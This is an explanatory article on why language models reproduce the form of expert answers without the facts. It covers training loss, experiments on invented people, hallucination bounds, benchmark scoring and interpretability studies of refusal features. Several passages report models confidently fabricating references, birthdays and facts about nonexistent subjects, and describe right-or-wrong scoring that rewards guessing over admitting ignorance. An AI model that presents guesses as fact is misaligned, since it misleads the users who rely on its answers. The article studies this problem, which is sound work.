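# How language models imitate the form of expert answers, and what retrieval changes

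## What is the difference between the form of an answer and its content?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare surname is usually several. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process doesn't label tokens as style or fact.

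The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers learned in training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. This lowers the average penalty −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The penalty is close to zero if the model gave the true token a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with answers written by experts. Developers of recent models usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

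Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, observe that next-token training has been surprisingly good at teaching models the style of many classes of text. They add that the output of models without further training for reasoning almost always looked reasonable but was often wrong. We need separate words for how an answer looks and whether it is correct to discuss that gap.

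### An invented citation, taken apart

The form of an answer is the layout, phrasing, tone and order of steps typical of answers of its kind. The content, or payload, is the particular claims, steps, names, numbers and sources that must be right for the answer to be right. Here is a sentence invented for the purpose, with the content in bold:

> In a randomised trial of **412** adults, **Hartmann and Oyelaran** (**2014**), writing in the **Journal of Applied Sleep Studies**, found that a **twenty-minute nap improved** recall of **word lists** by **11 per cent**, although the effect had faded **within a week**.

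Someone who knew nothing about naps could write the words that aren't in bold. A trial has a number of participants, a citation has surnames and a year, a result has a direction and a size, and a careful author adds a limitation. If you replaced each bold item with another of the same type, the sentence would read just as well, but it would describe a different study or one that doesn't exist.

Form and content can overlap. "Randomised" is a stock word in reports of this sort, but it also describes how the researchers assigned people to groups, and it is false if they ran a survey. The closing caveat is also both form and content, since readers take caveats as a sign of care and this one states a finding. A workable test for content is whether changing the words could make the answer wrong. In proofs and explanations of code, the content is often a step in the reasoning. For example, "Hence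 f is continuous" is a stock phrase in analysis textbooks, but whether continuity follows from the preceding lines is content.

### Where the content comes from

A model can get the content of an answer in three ways. It can recall a fact that training stored in its weights. It can read the fact in the user's prompt or in passages that a search step has fetched. Or it can work the fact out, typically by writing intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before the final answer. The model might recall the year 2014 in the nap sentence or read it in a library record, and it might calculate the 11 per cent from two group averages in the prompt.

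A model can keep writing even if all three routes fail. After "Hartmann and Oyelaran (" a four-digit year is almost certain to come next, even if nothing in the weights or the prompt favours 2014 over 2011, and the program will pick one. The result is a plausible filling, meaning words that suit the slot but that no memory, passage or derivation supports. A model can instead write that it does not know the year. When fillings make up a correctly formatted citation to a work that does not exist, the citation is usually called a fabricated reference. An answer has form without content when it has an expert's layout but has fillings or gaps in place of the payload.

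A finished answer seldom shows whether its content came from reasoning or from memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested this on open-weight reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions that the models already answered correctly. They fine-tuned a wrong answer into a model's memory, or added a misleading cue to the end of its reasoning trace, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured option B. Either manipulation could change the final answer. When the two pointed to different wrong answers, some final answers followed the cue and others the planted memory. Both manipulations were less effective on questions in mathematics and logic than in other fields, and less effective on larger models than on smaller ones. Models that had learned to reason by copying a stronger model's output were especially likely to write a chain of steps leading to the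 planted answer, which gave an answer from memory the form of a reasoned one.

The word "retrieval" in that paper's title has two common meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for producing an answer from the model's own memory. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) uses it for fetching outside documents while a model reasons. These meanings are nearly opposite, because fetching documents is the standard remedy for unreliable memory. From here on, "retrieval" means only fetching passages from an outside store or the web before the model answers. In the common design for this, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step supplies passages and a model writes from them.

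Form without content differs from lying. A liar believes one thing and asserts another in order to deceive, while a filling requires neither the belief nor the intention. Form without content also differs from hallucination, the general term for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, although the two overlap heavily. A one-line reply with the wrong date for a battle is a hallucination with hardly any expert form. An essay on the causes of a war that makes only true, general remarks in a historian's voice and discusses no documents contains no hallucination but very little content. If a model faithfully repeats an error from a retrieved page, its content is wrong, but the error is not a filling because it came from the page.

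### Can training on text teach more than form?

Researchers disagree about how much a text predictor can learn beyond form. The 2025 review *What does it mean to understand language?* finds no consensus on which kinds of meaning the statistics of language alone can capture.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known negative argument. They use "form" more broadly than the definition above, to cover any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. The whole nap sentence is form in their sense, including the year. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and those intents concern something outside language. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. They argue that a system trained only on strings cannot learn this relation, because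 its training data contains the expressions but not the intents.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns to predict one speaker's replies very well, then eventually cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages drew that reply before. But when she is fleeing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. Bender and Koller say more eavesdropping would not help, because people keep having new things to communicate about a changing world.

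They concede that text-only models learn a useful reflection of meaning, and that the argument does not cover training data that links words to something else, such as photographs, or program tests that pair inputs with outputs. The second concession matters a good deal now. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that the most capable models no longer train on text alone; most prominently, they also learn from human judgments of their answers.

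Cheng and Cotterell restate the argument in information theory. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context. The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who shares the context, and the second is the ambiguity that only the context could resolve. The larger their sum, the lower the ceiling on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words. They checked the ceiling on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out the pronoun. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy in naming the intended pronoun is about 93%. A crude rule (take the pronoun if the line has one, otherwise guess "I") reached 85%, and the six models they tested did not do considerably better.

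The result is sound, but it has limited bearing on expert answers. The ceiling would also hold for a person who read the same isolated lines. Databases and reference lists state the publication year of a real article outright, so a model does not need unspoken context to learn it, and neither argument predicts that the model will get the year wrong. Bender and Koller's argument would gain support if a class of failures persisted however much text was added but disappeared once the training data connected words to things.

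In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes a language model as rebuilding a likely completion word by word, whereas a database returns the stored record or nothing. He calls this rebuilding "approximate retrieval", which is recall from weights in the vocabulary above, and it applies more directly to the nap sentence. On his account, a model cannot guarantee an exact copy even of something in its training data, and the mixing that produces novel text also produces hallucinations.

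If he is right, performance should depend on familiar wording. His group tested this by giving models puzzles about stacking blocks, then the same puzzles with the names of the objects and actions disguised. The logic is identical, and conventional planning software has no trouble with the change. Kambhampati and colleagues report results for two models that are now old. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary puzzles and 1 of 600 disguised ones, which is strong evidence for approximate retrieval in that model. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 587 and 317. The drop shows that wording still mattered, but dependence on familiar wording alone cannot easily explain 317 solutions. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, accordingly called o1 an "approximate reasoner".

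The opposing view is that to predict text well enough, a model must represent whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a model that is good at guessing the next token must understand what in the world led to that token. On this view, for example, the best way to predict the last line of a calculation is to do the calculation.

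The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the training data included neither the rules nor images of the board, yet researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal in the edited position. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a text predictor learns only surface patterns. However, Othello is a very small world, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites later findings that the internal board is fragile, particularly where different positions allow the same next moves. This is roughly what we would expect if training develops a representation only as far as prediction requires.

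Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies human judgment and language models at Sapienza University of Rome, takes an extreme sceptical position in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body, and argues that a model cannot represent truth at all. The comparison illustrates form without content well, but as a general claim about how models work, it goes further than the evidence, given Othello-GPT and the next study.

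In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to carry out the procedure, in formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence answers to different questions of the same type. The mathematics was simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations) and the sample was a small part of the training data. Still, the pattern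 suggests that models recall facts from particular documents but learn procedures in a more general form.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models reason or match patterns. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, so it could not have copied the solution from a training document. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati accepts such results but still places the mechanism between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He attributes much of the progress in mathematics and code to training on answers that software can check. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies in the same article that the model reasons as a human would, and that the best-known experiments critical of model reasoning used models that are now obsolete.

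Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are ends of a spectrum, and that the layout of the training examples helps determine where a model falls. They fine-tuned a small model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions learned from worked solutions that restated the current equation at regular intervals. Another learned from solutions that listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" and "divide both sides by −4". Frequent restating gave higher accuracy from fewer examples, but a mistake in a restated equation tended to carry through to later lines. The version that listed only operations was no more accurate than a model trained to give the answer without working.

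## Why do language models learn the form before the facts?

Added up over a text and averaged over all texts x in the training distribution, the per-token penalty that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

Here p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It measures only how well the model predicts existing text, not whether the sentences the model writes are true. Most of the words in an expert answer are much easier to predict than the facts between them, so a model can lower its loss a lot by learning form alone.

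### A worked example

Suppose the training data contain short articles about many people, each giving the person's name and then the sentence "She was born on [date], and her birthplace was [city]." If we count each word, punctuation mark, date and city as one token, the sentence has ten tokens of form and two of fact. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens spreads its probability about evenly, so its loss on each token is about ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats.

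Suppose the model has learned the template. It gives each form token a probability of about 95%, for a loss of about 0.05 nats per token. It has also learned that a date fills the first gap and a city the second, but it can't predict which date or which city. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and 100 cities, the loss is ln 365 ≈ 5.9 nats for the date and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats for the city.

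| Stage of training | Ten form tokens | Date | City | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 108.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 129.8 |
| Template learned | 0.5 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Individual facts learned too | 0.5 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.5 |

The loss falls by over 90% before the model has learned any facts about individuals. Such a sentence written at this stage will read well, but its date and city will both be right only about once in 36,500 attempts. Learning everyone's facts would reduce the loss by only another 10.5 nats per sentence.

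The order of learning depends on both how often a pattern appears and how much learning it improves the model's predictions. Training on 100,000 such articles adjusts the weights towards the same template 100,000 times, but only one article gives a particular person's birthday. A model can therefore learn a common fact before a rare form. For example, we expect it to learn that Paris is the capital of France before it learns the layout of an obscure type of legal filing.

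### Experiments on invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this order in training runs. They invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. With help from a language model, they wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute, then produced biographies by filling in templates and shuffling the sentences. For each person, they reserved five of the 25 templates for each attribute for testing, so the model could not succeed by reciting a sentence from training. The model was small (44 million parameters) and saw about 32 biographies of each person during training.

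For comparison, the researchers calculated the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each attribute value is but nothing about individuals. With 800 possible cities, 200 universities, 100 fields of study, 500 employers and two centuries of dates, this loss is about 6.8 nats per attribute. The real model reached that level in a very short first phase. It then stopped improving, and its accuracy on individual attributes stayed near zero. It started to learn facts about individuals, such as where each person was born, only after this plateau.

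The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. One explanation is that a model needs several examples of the same person before it can learn that attributes belong to individuals, and with more people those examples are further apart. During the plateau, the model also develops its attention patterns, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences a prediction. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The same three phases appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in an architecture that does not use attention.

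Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Shortly after the plateau, its loss on these strangers rose above the yardstick because it put too much probability on wrong answers. Confident errors about strangers appeared at about the same time as knowledge of the people in the training data. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned, so its probabilities gave some indication of which answers were unreliable. During the plateau it would also have written false biographies, since a city picked from 800 is almost always wrong, but its probabilities accurately reflected how little it had learned.

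A model that has stored a fact may still be unable to use it in new wording. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had one biography, with the six facts always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, reworded and with the sentences shuffled. Rewording alone gave 41%, and shuffling the same sentences five times gave 70%.

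To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read the facts from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, they could not read the employer until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to the facts earlier in the text (roughly, "the person with this birthday and this degree works here") rather than to the person's name. When each person had several biographies with varied wording, all six facts were readable as soon as the person's name had appeared. Mixing questions into pretraining also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy even with one biography per person. If a model has seen a fact in only one source, the experiment suggests it could recite the fact when repeating that source, yet make it up when writing an essay.

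Both experiments used small models and facts that followed no pattern, so the percentages do not apply to commercial systems. The experiments are still good evidence about the order in which models learn form and facts, and about the mechanism behind it, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained.

### Rare facts

The best-known early measurement on real training data is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), which counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the people, places or things in both a question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents. The paper estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer questions well when few documents were relevant.

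Those models are now old. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that scaling has improved average performance, but failures persist on facts that rarely appear in the training data and on specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

In a variant of their experiment, Zucchet and colleagues made 8,000 of the 128,000 people appear eight times as often as the rest. Each of these celebrities had about 89 biographies, while everyone else had about 11, each worded differently. The model was confidently right about the celebrities but got only about half of the other people's attributes right.

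Text about celebrities can also help a model learn about other people. In the same study, making some people appear moderately more often than others shortened the plateau, probably because a few frequent names are enough for the model to develop its recall patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that training on varied biographies of some people improved answers about people who had only one. Whether a model can use a fact therefore depends partly on the rest of its training data.

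Rarity matters most for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which a model can only learn through repetition. But a model that has learned to compare numbers can compare two it has never seen together. This fits the contrast Ruis and colleagues found between facts and procedures.

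### How many errors should a good predictor make?

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible computer science title and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the researchers argue that we should expect such errors from any model that predicts text well. Their argument extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

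Among the statements of birthdays in a model's training data, for example, the "singleton rate" is the share that concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. This rate estimates how much the data leave out. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the remaining statements don't give that person's birthday is exactly the singleton rate. The chance that the next new statement concerns a person whose birthday isn't in the data is therefore close to the same rate. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

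For an unseen person, the training data contain no information about the right date, so a model that names one will be wrong 364 times in 365. A model that matches its training text will name dates about as often as the text does. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues show that with probability of at least 99%, the error rate of the pretrained model satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

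where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and δ measures miscalibration, explained below.

Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second term is then 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a model with δ near zero must be wrong at least 18% of the time, which the paper rounds to 20%. The third term depends heavily on the amount of data. With 1 million statements it is 0.12, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The paper also describes a calibrated method that, with 100 million statements, would be wrong no more than about 20% of the time, so the bound could not be much higher.

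The proof connects writing to classification. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen false ones. Use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If V is the set of valid responses, then

err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because each false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test. If the classifier rejects true statements, a calibrated model must still put a matching amount of probability on statements below the threshold, and very little of it can go to true ones. Spelling, grammar and politeness follow patterns, so a good model classifies them well and the bound predicts few errors. For unseen birthdays, the classifier does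 no better than chance, and the bound predicts that nearly every answer is wrong. The same training should therefore produce a model that is reliable on form but unreliable on rare facts.

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. The δ in the bound is a weaker measure of calibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the responses above the threshold with the total that the training distribution gives them. If the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those responses up or down would lower the cross-entropy loss, so pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero.

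The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that questions come from the same distribution as the training data, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail, which seems right. The theorem also assumes that correct answers are random and independent of each other, but real answers may be easier to predict. For instance, a surname is a clue to a birthplace, so a model can often do better than chance at guessing where someone was born, even if that person isn't in its training data.

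*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and that removing this limit requires a further assumption about how probability is distributed. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines a related trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output, without relying on calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments on how errors vary with calibration and the share of facts seen once, using controlled data such as statements about films. The results largely agree with the theory, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

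The bound does not explain fabricated references very well. Most publications appear in several places, such as the author's website, library indexes and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala made this point themselves in 2023 and suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause. Another possible cause, based on the biography experiments, is that several mentions may still be too few, or too similarly worded, for the model to learn a usable fact.

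Kalai and colleagues accept the most common objection, that a model can decline to answer. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly. Their theorem therefore applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training can reduce errors by making the model depart from its training text. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* also responds to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by noting that models can decline to answer. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining data would not be enough on its own. The theorem already allows for them, and a calibrated model would only imitate how often they occur, without matching them to the gaps in its own knowledge.

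### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that models can learn to abstain but still guess after further training because of how developers test them. On most tests, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is better than 0 however small p is. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average. In their 2025 paper, they reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

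To remedy this, they propose subtracting points for wrong answers, as some school exams do, and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

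In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the argument on four models from late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The percentages below follow from the scores they report.

| Model | Right / wrong without safeguard | Right / wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
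| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, yet it lowered the accuracy of every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The choice of scoring also changes the ranking. Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it abstained on about a third of the questions, and with a penalty of 1 point per error it comes second. (The researchers did not equalise settings or costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best.)

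When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the safeguard, the models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It is weaker evidence that such scores are the reason models guess, because the experiment did not measure how much benchmark results affect what developers train or release. Users also seldom say how confident they want a model to be, as the authors acknowledge.

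*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a change to the reward in training itself, using reinforcement learning to give models some credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. The paper's highlighted findings come from mathematics problems, where a model can check its working before deciding whether to answer, but it has no comparable way to check a birthday recalled from its weights.

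## What makes a model fill in a fact it does not have?

A language model produces a next token whether or not its weights contain the fact it needs. Researchers have read and altered the internal activity of models and worked out roughly how a model recalls a learned fact. Much of that process still runs when the fact is missing, and it tends to produce an answer of the right kind.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

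Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to each vector:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the token's vector after layer l. aₗ comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. mₗ comes from a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Attention has many heads, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it reads and what it copies from them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

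Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how models recall facts through these layers. They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", using only those the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"). At chosen layers, they blocked information from certain earlier tokens from reaching the last token, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

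The researchers found three steps. First, the early layers, mainly through their MLPs, add associated information to the vector at the last token of the name. When they converted this vector for "Iron Man" into words, the highest-scoring ones included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". This happens before the model processes the words that specify which fact about Iron Man is needed. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this step reduced the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Finally, in later layers, attention heads at the last token extract the matching fact from the name's vector. Blocking attention from the last token to the name in those layers reduced the probability by up to 60%.

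The last step is less selective than this suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some heads read the name and raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. "Italy" gets the highest score because both groups raise it. The question has very little effect on the heads that read the name. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball".

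This simplified example uses invented numbers and only four possible answers. The model adds the two contributions to get a score s for each country. The country's probability is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all four countries.

| Country | Score from the question | Score from "Colosseum" | Probability for the Colosseum | Probability for an unknown building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0 | 0 | 2% | 49% |
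| France | 2.5 | 0 | 1% | 30% |
| Italy | 2.0 | 5.0 | 97% | 18% |
| Chad | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 2% |

If a model has learned nothing about a building, the building's name does not raise the score of any particular country, but the question still raises the scores of countries in general. The model therefore names a country, probably one that often appears in answers to similar questions.

### When the subject is unknown

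Chughtai and colleagues studied only facts that the model could recall, so the last column of the table is an inference from their results. It fits what models write about invented subjects. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about such subjects, using 200 made-up questions for each of 15 relations, such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. The right response was always to decline, but models placed "Tedoso Hall" in the United States and the star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius.

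Models answered some kinds of question much more readily than others, and Lu and colleagues propose an explanation. For some relations, one formula approximately converts the vector of any subject into the vector of its answer:

ô = W s + b

Here s is the subject's vector, ô is the predicted vector of the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject. The formula therefore returns a result for an invented subject too, probably near other answers of the same type. The researchers fitted a formula to real examples of each relation and scored how well it predicted examples they had held back. The higher a relation's score, the more often models answered questions about invented subjects instead of declining, with a correlation between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model. The formula predicted a landmark's country well and a company's chief executive poorly.

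The same structure may help with real facts. When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on relations that the formula fitted well. But Lu and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. Some relations have fewer plausible answers, which could make guessing easier. The study's statistical controls reduce this concern but don't remove it.

Earlier and smaller models often couldn't produce a plausible guess. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues gave models the start of a list whose stated length was greater than the number of real items, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", when there are five. Small models tended to repeat items once they ran out, while larger ones invented more new items. With made-up subjects, such as the works of a manga artist who does not exist, invented answers rose from about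 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and no model abstained. More pretraining, and training to follow instructions, also made models repeat less and invent more.

Those prompts required 25 items and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The shift from repeating items to inventing them still matters, because an invented item has to fit the list. That takes more skill than repeating an earlier item, so as models got better at form, these failures became harder to notice.

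### Why models sometimes decline

Developers now train many models to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what this training produces. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced how these raise or lower each other's activity. They then tested the results by turning features up or down in the original model.

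One example uses the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't associate with any sport. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in the chat format, the model's response was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. Features related to sport still promoted the name of a sport in the chat case, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect.

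The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, so declining appears to be the default. Unfamiliar names activate them further. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppress them, and it replies "basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known" features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, including chess, instead of declining. Turning those features down for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty.

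Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four types of subject. One feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

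To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and preventing it from representing that feature made it decline much less often. Turning up the "known" feature only slightly changed how often the model declined overall, but it could lead the model to invent a fluent answer. For example, the model at first declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born. With the "known" feature turned up, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his birthday as August 1, 1994. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

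The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened this feature, the attention heads that normally extract facts from a name attended less to the name, even if the subject was famous. The researchers found the features in the base model, before chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal of familiarity that later training links to refusals.

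This account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter. Still, two groups using different models both found that some features track whether a name is familiar and influence whether the model answers, which makes this broad picture more credible.

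### A familiar name without the fact

A familiarity signal is a poor guide to whether the model has stored a particular fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, it declined. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write.

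Karpathy's name had activated some of the same "known" features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly, and these features suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known" features down far enough, the model declined to answer. Without this change, the model recalled no suitable paper and gave a well-known deep learning title, based on its general association between Karpathy and that field. This may help explain fabricated references, which the statistical bound in the previous section explained poorly. An author's name can be familiar enough to prevent the model from declining even if it can't recall the titles of the author's papers.

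*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, using the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Before a model began its answer, a simple measure of how concentrated its internal activity was could separate famous names from invented ones. The measure scored at least 0.94 for athletes in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It also separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones, so it was not just detecting odd-looking names.

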